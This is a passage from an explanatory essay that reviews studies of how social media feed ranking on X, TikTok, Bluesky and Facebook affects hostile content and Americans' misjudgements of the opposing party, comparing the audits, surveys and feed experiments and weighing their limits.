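The audits by Milli, Epstein, Morosini and their colleagues all examined X in 2023 and 2024. X has since changed its ranking, so its feeds may now be more or less hostile. The audits are still good evidence that an engagement-based feed can amplify hostility, but their percentages describe X's feeds in those years.

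### TikTok

TikTok is the first place to look for the same pattern outside X, because recommendations supply almost everything in its main feed. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues set up sock puppet accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia between April and November 2024. Each partisan account watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Of 567 attempts, 323 gave usable results. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

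The researchers used votes from three language models to classify whether each video supported or attacked a party. This method relied on transcripts, which only about a quarter of the recommended videos had, but the researchers found a similar partisan mix in a sample of videos without transcripts.

Accounts trained on Democratic videos got about 7.5% more content from the other side than accounts trained on Republican videos did. The Republican accounts got about 11.8% more content from their own side than the Democratic accounts got from theirs. Videos attacking a party accounted for most of the difference, and PsyPost quotes Ibrahim as saying the skew was concentrated in anti-Democratic content.

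This resembles the pattern on X, where left-leaning users also saw more content from opponents. On TikTok, the opposing videos shown to Democratic accounts seem to have been mostly attacks on Democrats. But a video can attack a party without being rude. A patient explanation of why Kamala Harris's economic plan wouldn't work would count as anti-Democratic, and its author might be the kind of calm critic that feeds are said to lack.

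Popularity doesn't easily explain the skew. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated what a feed would contain if TikTok chose videos by likes, comments, views, shares or followers, and none of these produced as large a gap. They estimated that a hidden measure of engagement could explain the gap only if the parties differed on it 98 times as much as they did on likes. Their sock puppet accounts only watched videos, so angry replies from those accounts can't explain it either.

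The study shows that TikTok treated Democratic and Republican accounts differently, but without a chronological baseline it can't show whether ranking made either group's feed more hostile than an unranked one. Its findings may also not hold for long. Data collection stopped on 11 November 2024 because TikTok had become better at detecting bots, and *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that TikTok audits are hard to reproduce and quickly go out of date.

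### Calm critics went uncounted

These four audits recorded anger, hostility, values, toxicity or party, but none measured whether opponents knew the subject or had answered the best case for the other side. A reply of "lol no" under a budget proposal is neither toxic nor obviously angry, but it doesn't explain the objection. So the audits give direct evidence that ranking can add hostility, while the claim that feeds rarely show calm critics is an inference.

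Milli and colleagues came closest to measuring how often feeds show calm, informed critics. They asked users how each political post made them feel about the other side. Users felt better about their opponents after only about 2.6% of political posts, and this figure was almost the same in both feeds. A little over a fifth of all posts were political, so someone who read 30 posts per visit would find one that improved their view of the other side every five or six visits.

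This measure doesn't count calm critics directly, because a good argument from an opponent may leave a reader's feelings about the other side unchanged, and an ally's kind words about that side could improve them. But if calm critics often leave a good impression, both the ranked and chronological feeds had very few of them, and ranking didn't make them noticeably rarer. Switching to a chronological feed would have removed some of the hostility without adding many calm critics.

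Perhaps users don't follow calm opponents, or they seldom post. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome respectful posts from the other side, but say they couldn't tell from their study, possibly because such posts were uncommon among the twenty or so that each user rated.

In a direct test, readers or judges from both parties would rate opponents' posts for civility, accuracy and strength of argument. The posts would come from the ranked feed, the chronological feed and a random sample of everything opponents posted that day. If calm critics wrote 30% of the posts in the random sample but only 5% of those in either feed, the problem would be in how posts reach people. If they wrote 5% of the posts in all three, the feeds would accurately reflect how few posts come from calm critics, and a better ranking rule would have to give them a much larger share of the feed than their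 share of posts.

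## How far users misjudge the other side, and how feeds contribute

Users can't compare their feed with everything their opponents wrote that day, so they have to judge opponents by the posts they see. In a simpler version of the cycle lane example, again with invented numbers, 50 of a user's 1,000 opponents are hostile. Each posts ten times as often as a calm opponent, and each hostile post is four times as likely as a calm one to appear in the feed. The feed then shows 2,000 hostile posts (50 × 10 × 4) for every 950 calm ones, so 5% of the opponents supply 68% of the posts.

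A user who knew both factors could undo the distortion. Hostile posts outnumber calm ones by about 2.1 to 1 on this screen. Dividing that ratio by 10 for the extra posting and by 4 for the extra visibility gives 0.053 hostile people for each calm one, which matches the original 5%. A user who corrected only for the posting would estimate that 17% of people are hostile, and one who corrected only for the ranking would estimate 34%.

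Hardly anyone knows either factor. The ranking factor varies between users and changes whenever the platform adjusts its weights. Counting names instead of posts would do little to correct for frequent posters, because on a platform with millions of opponents, twenty hostile posts will usually come from twenty different people.

### The right number of posts from the wrong number of people

Americans make roughly the mistake this arithmetic predicts. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) told 295 people about an earlier study of Reddit, which counted a comment as severely toxic if software estimated that nine in ten readers would see it that way. Participants then guessed what percentage of active accounts had posted at least one such comment in 18 months. The average guess was 38%, and the true figure was 3.1%.

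Those few accounts wrote a third of everything on Reddit, toxic or not, so each wrote about 16 times as much as the average account outside the group. Participants guessed 38% for that share. They seem to have had a fair idea of how much these accounts wrote, but to have greatly overestimated how many people were writing it.

A looser idea of "toxic" doesn't seem to explain the overestimates. Lee and colleagues showed 20 of the comments to another 185 people, who were good at picking out the ones the software had labelled severely toxic. These people still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted a severely toxic comment, and all but eight of them overestimated.

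This check doesn't settle the matter, because people can tell vile comments from ordinary ones without knowing exactly where the software draws the line. With a looser threshold, which counts a comment as severely toxic if only half of readers would call it that, 33% of accounts had posted at least one. The average guess across the team's three studies was 41%, so the looser threshold shrinks the error from 38 percentage points to 8.

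These participants were also judging Reddit users in general, whatever their politics. Studies of how Democrats and Republicans see each other are more relevant to the anti-bubble.

### Guesses about the other party

Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 Americans in March 2015 what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups people associate with that party.

| Group | True share | Average guess by the party's own supporters | Average guess by the other party's supporters |
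|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are black | 24% | 39% | 46% |
| Democrats in a union | 11% | 37% | 44% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6% | 29% | 38% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 9% | 25% | 36% |
| Republicans earning over $250,000 | 2% | 33% | 44% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34% | 43% | 44% |
| Republicans who live in the South | 36% | 40% | 44% |
| Republicans aged 65 or over | 21% | 38% | 44% |

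People misjudged the other party more than their own, but they were badly wrong about both. Republicans thought a third of Republicans earned more than $250,000, even though they presumably meet plenty of other Republicans. A feed that hides or distorts opponents can't be the main explanation for people's errors about their own party.

Ahler and Sood suggest that a trait becomes part of a group's stereotype when it is much more common inside the group than outside it, even if it is rare in both. In the cycle lane dispute, suppose 5% of objectors wish cyclists harm, compared with 0.5% of other residents, while 60% of objectors worry about deliveries, compared with 40% of other residents. Ill will is ten times as common among objectors as among other residents, while worry about deliveries is only one and a half times as common. The ill will is therefore more likely to become the stereotype,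 although 95% of objectors don't share it. This could happen even if residents saw a representative sample of objectors.

Survey answers can also exaggerate such errors, but addressing three possible causes did not make guesses much more accurate in an online experiment that Ahler and Sood ran with 382 people. They offered one set of participants a bonus for each nearly correct answer, in case some were overstating a group's share to insult the other party. They asked another set for figures adding up to 100 across all the groups in a category, in case some were bad at percentages. They first showed a third set each group's share of the whole population, in case people didn't know it.

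People who are unsure of a percentage also tend to pick something near the middle, and a bonus might not stop them. The Democrats' guesses seem to fit this pattern. They averaged 44% for all four Republican groups, whose true shares ran from 2% to 36%, so the size of the error depended almost entirely on how rare the group was. But hedging can't explain all of the error, because people gave higher figures for these groups within the parties than within the population.

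### The "perception gap"

Composition is only a rough guide to what opponents think. More in Common, an organisation that works to reduce political division, asked about opinions directly in *The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019). The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,100 Americans for the report in the week after the 2018 midterm elections. Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with statements on subjects such as policing and immigration, then guessed what percentage of the other party agreed with similar statements.

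On average, partisans thought 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when only about 30% did. The American broadcaster VOA gives examples from both sides. Republicans thought almost half of Democrats believed that most police are bad people, but only 15% did. Democrats thought about half of Republicans would agree that properly controlled immigration can be good for America, but 85% did.

"Extreme" here means what the other party considers extreme. More in Common accepts that different statements would probably have produced different gaps. The choice of statements matters because most people rejected the extreme view on the typical statement, so people who were unsure were likely to guess too high. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have overestimated extremism by about 20 points, compared with the actual overestimate of 25.

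Heterodox Academy, which promotes open debate in universities, defends the finding by pointing to similar results from many kinds of sample, including nationally representative ones. This addresses the worry that More in Common surveyed unusual people, but not the worry about guessing percentages, which could affect every sample similarly.

Ignorance alone doesn't explain the differences between respondents well, though. About a quarter of Americans (26%) said they shared political posts on social media. Those who did had an average gap of 29 points, compared with 18 for those who didn't, according to the website for More in Common's *The Perception Gap*. The people who didn't post were thus about as accurate as someone who answers 50% every time. Those who posted were noticeably less accurate, so they had probably picked up a false picture of their opponents somewhere.

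People's misjudgment of the other side may not come from feeds. Yudkin and colleagues found that users of most kinds of media, including newspapers, talk radio and local news, misjudged the other side more. People who followed the news "most of the time" were almost three times as far off as those who followed it "only now and then". In Ahler and Sood's survey, those who followed public affairs most closely made the most distorted guesses about seven of the eight groups. Committed partisans may simply read more, post more and think worse of the other side.

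Posting about politics can spread misjudgements of the other side even if it doesn't cause them. Much of what users see about their opponents comes from allies, and the allies who post about politics misjudge those opponents more than those who don't post.

### Seeing more anger than the author felt

Readers can also misjudge how outraged a post's author is. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked people who had posted political tweets how outraged they had felt, then asked other people to judge the authors' outrage from the tweets. The study had 333 authors and 650 observers, according to PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (2023). The observers saw more outrage than the authors reported, but didn't overestimate happiness in the same way. The error was larger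 among observers who spent more time learning about politics on social media.

Tweeters' own reports of how they felt may not be a perfect standard. Someone who tweets "this is a disgrace" to please their followers may be perfectly calm, and a reader who thinks they are furious has read the words correctly. Brady acknowledges this in comments published by Nordot. He says early data suggest that such posturing can't fully explain the effect, but that the study wasn't designed to separate tweeters' motives from readers' bias.

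This adds a second error to the one in the opening example, and it matters most when the feed is fair. If readers mistake one calm post in ten for a hostile one, the apparent share of hostile posts rises only from 68% to 71% in the skewed feed, but from 5% to 14.5% in a feed where all 1,000 opponents appear equally often. Fixing the ranking would therefore leave some of the misjudgement in place.

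Brady and colleagues also ran experiments with feeds they had assembled. Some participants saw a feed full of tweets whose outrage readers tend to overestimate. These participants thought that the whole network was more outraged and that its members found hostile language more acceptable, disliked the other side more and held more extreme views. After correcting an error that had duplicated some observations in the first three studies, Carriere (2026) reproduced all the reported effects in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*. This is reassuring about the calculations, although Carriere used the same data.

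The experiments show that some sets of posts can distort people's picture of a network, but a platform's ranking might not produce such a set.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Brady and another team tested this with working feeds. Their paper, *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They could build the feeds themselves because Bluesky allows custom ranking. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, they randomly gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds:

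- an engagement-based feed modelled on those of the big platforms
- a chronological feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the prominence of the extreme, prolific accounts that engagement ranking tends to favour

The researchers surveyed participants every week, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. It also led users to believe there was more hostility between the parties. Because participants were randomly assigned to feeds, this is much better evidence that ranking changes beliefs than any survey of people's media habits.

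However, the belief that changed was about the user's own network. Kellogg Insight quotes Brady as saying that users of the engagement feed "think that your network really doesn't like the other political side". Bluesky's users lean left, so most participants' networks probably consisted largely of allies. A Democrat in the experiment may have come to overestimate how much other Democrats despise Republicans, which is different from overestimating how many Republicans are hateful. This fits the Twitter audit, in which at least half of the hostile posts came from the reader's own side.

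The other result, which surprised the researchers, was that users of the engagement feed thought toxic language was less acceptable to their network than it really was, according to Kellogg Insight. Seeing more toxic posts might reasonably have led them to conclude that their network tolerated such language. Brady's explanation is that toxic posts often come with a fight, and users who see the fight infer that people disapprove.

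Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", the reverse of what Kellogg Insight reports. Kellogg Insight's version is more likely to be right because it matches Brady's explanation. Both accounts also describe the result as unexpected, which would hardly be the case if seeing toxic posts had made them seem normal.

If so, the field result also conflicts with the 2023 experiments, in which an outraged feed made hostile language seem more acceptable. The results may differ because outrage isn't the same as toxicity, and people may well approve of anger at injustice while disliking insults. They may also differ because real feeds show the quarrels a post sets off, while a handful of tweets in an experiment may not. A hostile feed doesn't push every belief in the same direction. Someone can decide that both parties hate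 each other and also that most people wish the shouting would stop.

The diversified feed gave users a more accurate sense of how acceptable others find toxic posts than the engagement feed did. After the election, its users also enjoyed Bluesky more. Northwestern University calls the rise in perceived animosity significant but doesn't say how large it was, so the effect could be small. Two months may also be too short to change beliefs people have built up over years.

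### The funhouse mirror

The psychologist Jay Van Bavel brings many of these findings together in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026). A Facebook executive said in 2020 that the site held up a mirror to society. Van Bavel thinks it works more like a funhouse mirror, because a small number of extreme voices dominate the discussion and mislead everyone else about public opinion. He calls the result "false polarization", according to *The Funhouse Mirror*, an interview published by the Sustainable Media Center (2026). People think they are hopelessly divided because those who agree with one another mostly don't post.

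Van Bavel reports that about 10% of American accounts produce 97% of political posts. If that is right, an average account in that 10% writes about 290 times as many political posts as an average account outside it. Van Bavel also says these accounts come from the political extremes and that the most extreme are the most hostile. The factor of ten in the opening example may therefore be too low, although many people who post constantly about politics must be civil.

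If a tenth of accounts write nearly everything, a chronological feed would be distorted too, and platforms only chose to add to that distortion. This makes it harder to blame them for all of it. Van Bavel, however, regards the distortion as a choice, citing reports that Facebook once gave an angry reaction five times the weight of a like.

Other sources may also contribute to the misjudgement. Newspapers and talk radio are associated with wider perception gaps, as social media are, and politicians' posts have become a poorer guide to how they vote. If social media were the main source, heavy users should misjudge the other side more than light users do. Lee and colleagues found no significant link between the accuracy of people's guesses and the time they spent on Reddit or on social media generally. Brady and colleagues did find a link between accuracy and time spent learning about politics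 on social media. Both results could be right, since a heavy user who mostly watches gardening videos sees few angry partisans.

Some of the hostility is real, too. *The event-driven nature of online political hostility* (Rasmussen and Petersen, 2023) traced every major shift in political hostility on Twitter during the 2020 election year to offline events. Users in the most hostile and like-minded networks magnified these events, but divisive events also drew in people who hadn't been inclined to hostility before. A user who thinks opponents have become angrier this week may therefore be right, even if they are wrong about how many are angry. Similarly, fewer Democrats believe that most police are bad people than Republicans imagine, by a wide margin, but 15% do.

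A Pew Research Center survey (2019) asked American social media users what they generally find when they talk about politics there with people they disagree with. Some 67% said they turn out to have less in common than they thought, up from 64% in 2016, and 26% said they have more. If people exaggerate their differences to begin with, as Yudkin and colleagues found, they should usually discover more common ground than they expected when they talk to a typical opponent. The survey therefore suggests that the opponents people talk to online are untypical, which would fit Van Bavel's point about the sample, or that arguing there makes both sides behave worse.

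If false beliefs cause some of the harm, correcting them should help. Lee and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of their 611 participants how few Reddit accounts post severely toxic comments, and described findings from two related studies. Compared with a control group that read about Reddit's history, these participants felt more positive, saw less moral decline in the country, and had a better idea of how many other Americans want less harmful content online. However, they were no less cynical about people and no more trusting.

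In a similar study by Ahler and Sood, people who learned the true make-up of the other party rated its supporters about 6 degrees warmer on a feeling thermometer than people who had neither guessed nor learned it. But most of that improvement also appeared in a group who only wrote down their guesses. Learning the correct figures added 1.5 degrees, which was not statistically significant. Ahler and Sood think putting a number on a stereotype makes people notice how implausible it is.

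## Whether changing the feed changes feelings about the other side

In Ahler and Sood's study, learning the facts about the other party hardly improved people's feelings towards it, and some researchers doubt that changing a feed would do much more. On this limited-effects view, feeds influence what people see, and perhaps what they believe about opponents, but feelings about opponents have other, older causes.

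Americans disliked the other party before social feeds existed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over the last four decades. Facebook didn't exist for the first half of that period. Someone who has voted against a party for twenty years has also heard about it from parents, colleagues and television, and a few weeks of different posts must compete with all of that. On Facebook, most of those posts aren't even about politics. Nyhan and colleagues add that persuasion is always difficult and may be especially so during a contentious presidential election.

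The main evidence for this view comes from experiments that changed the feeds of tens of thousands of people and found no change in how they felt about the other side.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta, which owns both platforms, ran these experiments with outside academics during the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to monitor the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

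Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an article from Princeton SPIA, at the lead author's university. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but more politics and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their affective polarisation, political knowledge and positions on issues didn't change significantly.

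Two features of the trial may have weakened the treatment. Iyer reports that some participants spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, where software also chooses what people watch. Participants' friends still had ranked feeds, so a chronological feed could contain posts that ranking had first brought to those friends.

Nyhan and colleagues tested the effect of the bubble more directly. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of 23,377 Facebook users. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because sources that leaned neither way filled more than half of the space this freed.

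None of the eight main measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation, changed. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction. Within their sample, they could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 SD, which is less than half a degree if ratings have an SD of 20 degrees. This is strong evidence that bubbles on Facebook weren't sustaining people's dislike of opponents from month to month.

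The Facebook experiment is much weaker evidence about hostility. The average user in the control group saw 267 posts a day, about 8 of them uncivil by Facebook's measure. The average treated user saw about 7 uncivil ones. Removing one rude post a day would probably not change anyone's view of the other party, even if rude posts in general do a lot of harm.

A third trial removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months. If users dislike their opponents partly because allies keep passing on the worst examples, this should have reduced polarisation. Princeton SPIA reports that polarisation didn't change in this trial either, although participants ended up knowing less about the news. However, the trial also removed useful reshares, and it may have missed screenshots posted to mock opponents. Hiding political advertisements for six weeks also had no detectable effect on polarisation,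 according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

Guess told Princeton SPIA that ranking and sharing features substantially shape people's experience of the platforms, but that there is "limited evidence" that they affect people's attitudes and behaviour elsewhere. In a *Nature* commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) likewise thought the results showed the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

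### Meta's emergency measures

The ranked feed in these trials differed slightly from Facebook's usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to it around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes.

Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate the measures' effect. After election day, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the measures had applied throughout the trial and caused the whole 24% fall, the share would have been about 22% lower without them. This estimate is rough because the measures covered about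 half of the trial and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

This is a serious objection to the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from bad information, but it matters less for feelings about opponents. Participants who kept the ranked feed may have had a better version than usual, which would make the chronological feed look less beneficial than it normally is. However, Bagchi and colleagues offer no evidence that anyone's feelings would have changed without the emergency measures. The objection also applies less to Nyhan and colleagues' trial, because both groups had ranked feeds and the measures presumably reached both.

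### Turning X's algorithm on and off

All the Facebook trials took away something people were used to. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people start using a ranked feed. In the summer of 2023, 24% of their participants were using X's chronological feed and 76% its ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so some people switched to the ranked feed, some switched away from it, and the rest kept the feed they had. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

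| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD (not significant) |
| All questions on policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
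| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD (not significant) | 0.00 SD (not significant) |

Switching people from a chronological feed to a ranked one made their opinions slightly more conservative, mainly among Republicans and independents. For example, 40.9% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't make their opinions less conservative.

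Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people followed. If the ranked feed leads someone to follow an activist, that activist's posts can then reach them in either feed. X's ranking promoted political activists, and people who turned it on became more likely to follow conservative ones. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would now contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Those who turned the algorithm off had often used it for a long time before the study, and they kept following the accounts it had led them to.

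Leaving the platform also stops people seeing those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised, which fits their explanation.

People weren't randomly assigned to their original feeds, though. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and heavier users of X. The results stayed similar when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who seek out a setting may also differ in ways that no survey records. The participants also weren't new to X, as sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

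The study suggests that an algorithm can have an effect even if turning it off has none. But feelings about the other side didn't change when the algorithm was turned on either. Someone can come to care more about immigration and less about Ukraine and still dislike Democrats as much as before.

Part of the result also counts somewhat against the idea that seeing more opponents in a feed increases dislike. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked ones. One might expect Democrats to feel less warmly toward the other side if most of the additional posts were obnoxious, but the researchers classified posts by political leaning and type of account, so they can't say how many were hostile. Their sample was also too small for reliable comparisons between the parties.

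### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the position of hostile political posts in participants' feeds. The experiment ran on X in the summer of 2024, and *Science* published it the following year. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked every political post for eight things, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up about a third of the political posts that participants saw and about a tenth of all the posts they saw.

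The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained some politics. After three days with their ordinary feeds, the extension changed the feeds of the treated participants for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so treated participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, it added an average of about 11 hostile posts per person per day.

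People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Either effect could be close to zero, but they went in opposite directions, as expected if the posts affect feelings. Short surveys in the feed gave similar results (3.24 degrees warmer and 2.56 colder). About three quarters of the participants hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

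Hostile posts also affected people's moods while they were scrolling. Participants who saw fewer of them rated themselves about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated themselves about 5 points angrier. By the final survey, the differences in emotion were no longer significant.

The extension added posts that were "attitudinally-aligned", meaning that they came from the participant's own side. A Democrat in this group saw more Democrats attacking Republicans, and then felt colder towards Republicans. The experiment therefore tested the effect of hostile allies, and doesn't show that hostile opponents in a feed make people dislike the other side.

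The other experiment doesn't isolate hostile opponents either, because it moved down hostile posts from both sides. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, allies wrote at least half of the hostile posts in every group's feed. If that was still true a year and a half later, when the experiment ran, most of the posts the extension moved down may also have been attacks by the participant's own side on the other. Moving down opponents' hostile posts could account for some, all or none of the improvement.

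So a feed can make people like their opponents less without showing them any opponents. In the cycle lane dispute, the lane's supporters may start hating the objectors just from reading each other's posts about them, and showing supporters calm, informed objectors wouldn't remove those posts.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they posted, liked or shared. But the experiment was too small to show that calmer feeds don't reduce engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. If that difference is real, it is a fall of about a sixth, and even a much smaller fall would matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

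The researchers also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, a ranking system could fill a feed with hostility mainly because it promotes political posts, which are often hostile on X.

### Six months on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tried the same technique for longer and on more platforms. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose better ranking rules, chose three entries and added two rules of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied one of the five rules to each treated participant's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, while a control group kept the normal feeds. The analysis covers 9,386 people.

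One rule moved up posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned. A second rule did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage. The others added posts that contradict stereotypes of the two parties, posts that supporters of both parties would probably value, or news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

Taken together, the five rules reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, which is as much as the long-term trend widens it in two and a half years. Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards opponents and found an effect of 2.11 degrees. Stray and colleagues consider the two results similar, but the gap between party ratings also shrinks when people cool towards their own side. Participants in the longer trial both warmed towards opponents and cooled towards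 their own side, so their feelings about opponents must have improved by less than 1.5 degrees.

All five rules seemed to reduce polarisation, but only two of the effects were statistically significant on their own. Moving constructive posts up and outrage down reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD, and adding news reduced it by 0.044 SD. Moving constructive posts up without moving outrage down had no significant effect, but the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other, so the data don't show that reducing outrage made the difference. The news rule did as well as any other without targeting hostile posts. It may have worked by diluting them, since news made up as much as 15% of the resulting feed.

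Other attitudes mostly did not change. Participants trusted people in general 1.7 points more on a 100-point scale, but they had no more empathy for the other side and no less support for partisan violence. The researchers found significant effects on three of their ten main outcomes, and testing that many made a chance finding more likely than testing polarisation alone. Only about 3,700 people answered the last survey. However, the extension worked only on computers, and most people read their feeds mainly on phones, so the study probably understated the effects.

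### How much hostility each experiment removed

These results conflict less than the headlines about them, because the experiments changed people's feeds by very different amounts. The Facebook trials seem to have shared a control group, since they report identical figures for it. That makes a rough comparison possible:

| Experiment | Hostile or uncivil posts removed per person per day | Length of treatment | Effect on feelings |
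|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, fewer like-minded sources | about 1 of 8 | 3 months | none detected |
| Facebook, chronological feed | about 4 of 8 | 3 months | none detected |
| X, hostile posts moved down | about 15 of 17 | 1 week | 2.11 degrees warmer |

"Uncivil" posts on Facebook and "hostile" posts on X are different categories. A swear word about a football result could count as uncivil on Facebook, while a polite post in favour of jailing the other party's leaders could count as hostile on X. If anything, this difference makes the contrast sharper, because the posts that Piccardi and colleagues moved were all about politics and many of the uncivil ones on Facebook probably weren't.

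Gauthier and colleagues may also have found no effect on feelings because switching feeds removes few hostile posts. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, Twitter's ranked feed had only about 3 more hostile posts per hundred than its chronological feed, while Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly 10 per hundred. If feelings change in proportion to the number of hostile posts removed, switching from one of X's own feeds to the other should change them by about 0.7 degrees. That is about 0.03 SD if the SD is 20 degrees, and an experiment the size of Gauthier and colleagues' could easily have missed it.

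Removing an algorithm is a poor way to find out how hostile posts affect feelings about the other side, because it changes many things slightly and some of the changes may cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, contained less incivility but more political content. If less incivility improves people's feelings and more political content worsens them, a trial could find no overall change even though both effects are real.

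This explanation supports the view that hostile posts matter, but it also suggests that returning to a chronological feed would have a limited effect. If removing nine tenths of the hostile posts improves feelings by about 2 degrees, removing only those that ranking adds would improve them by much less, at least over a few weeks.

### Weeks and years

In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) reject the claim, sometimes made by supporters of the limited-effects view, that the Facebook trials prove feeds haven't made people dislike each other more. They imagine asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week to test whether it works. The users would still speak Spanish afterwards, but nobody would conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Beliefs and attitudes acquired over years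 on a platform may be equally slow to fade.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes a similar point about teenagers' mental health. Critics of social media worry about what happens when people join and stay for years, whereas most experiments measure what happens when people who joined long ago leave for a few weeks. Someone who is used to comparing herself with others online may keep doing it after she quits. A habit of despising the other party could persist in the same way.

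The trial by Nyhan and colleagues could have found nothing even if Facebook had been an important cause of polarisation for a decade. Suppose feeds cause half of the long-term rise in affective polarisation, or 0.3 degrees a year. If removing that cause for three months stops the rise but doesn't reverse it, the change prevents about 0.075 degrees. With an SD of 20 degrees, that is 0.004 SD, about a fifth of the smallest change the trial could detect.

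But two findings count against this defense of the theory. First, Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how many years people had been on Facebook. If long use had hardened people's feelings, recent members should have responded more, although by 2020 there may have been too few of them to tell. Second, the effect that Piccardi and colleagues found was too fast to be part of a slow accumulation. At 2 degrees a week, people's ratings of the other party would reach the end of the scale within a year. The change looks more like a temporary response to what people had read recently. The longer trial also suggests this, since six months of treatment had no larger effect than one week had, though that trial used different rules and affected fewer of the posts people saw.

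Recent posts might push feelings up or down by a couple of degrees while years of use slowly change the level those feelings return to. Piccardi and colleagues questioned their participants the day after the experiment ended, so their results don't show whether even the effect of recent posts lasted a week.

### One person's feed and everyone's posts

None of these experiments changed what other people posted, so they couldn't measure the influence that Clementson says ranking has on posters. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment on an Indian video platform that switched off personalised recommendations for some users in a sample of 8 million. The platform had about 200 million users, so even an experiment this large left video makers' incentives unchanged. The study measured what people did with toxic content, not how they felt about other people.

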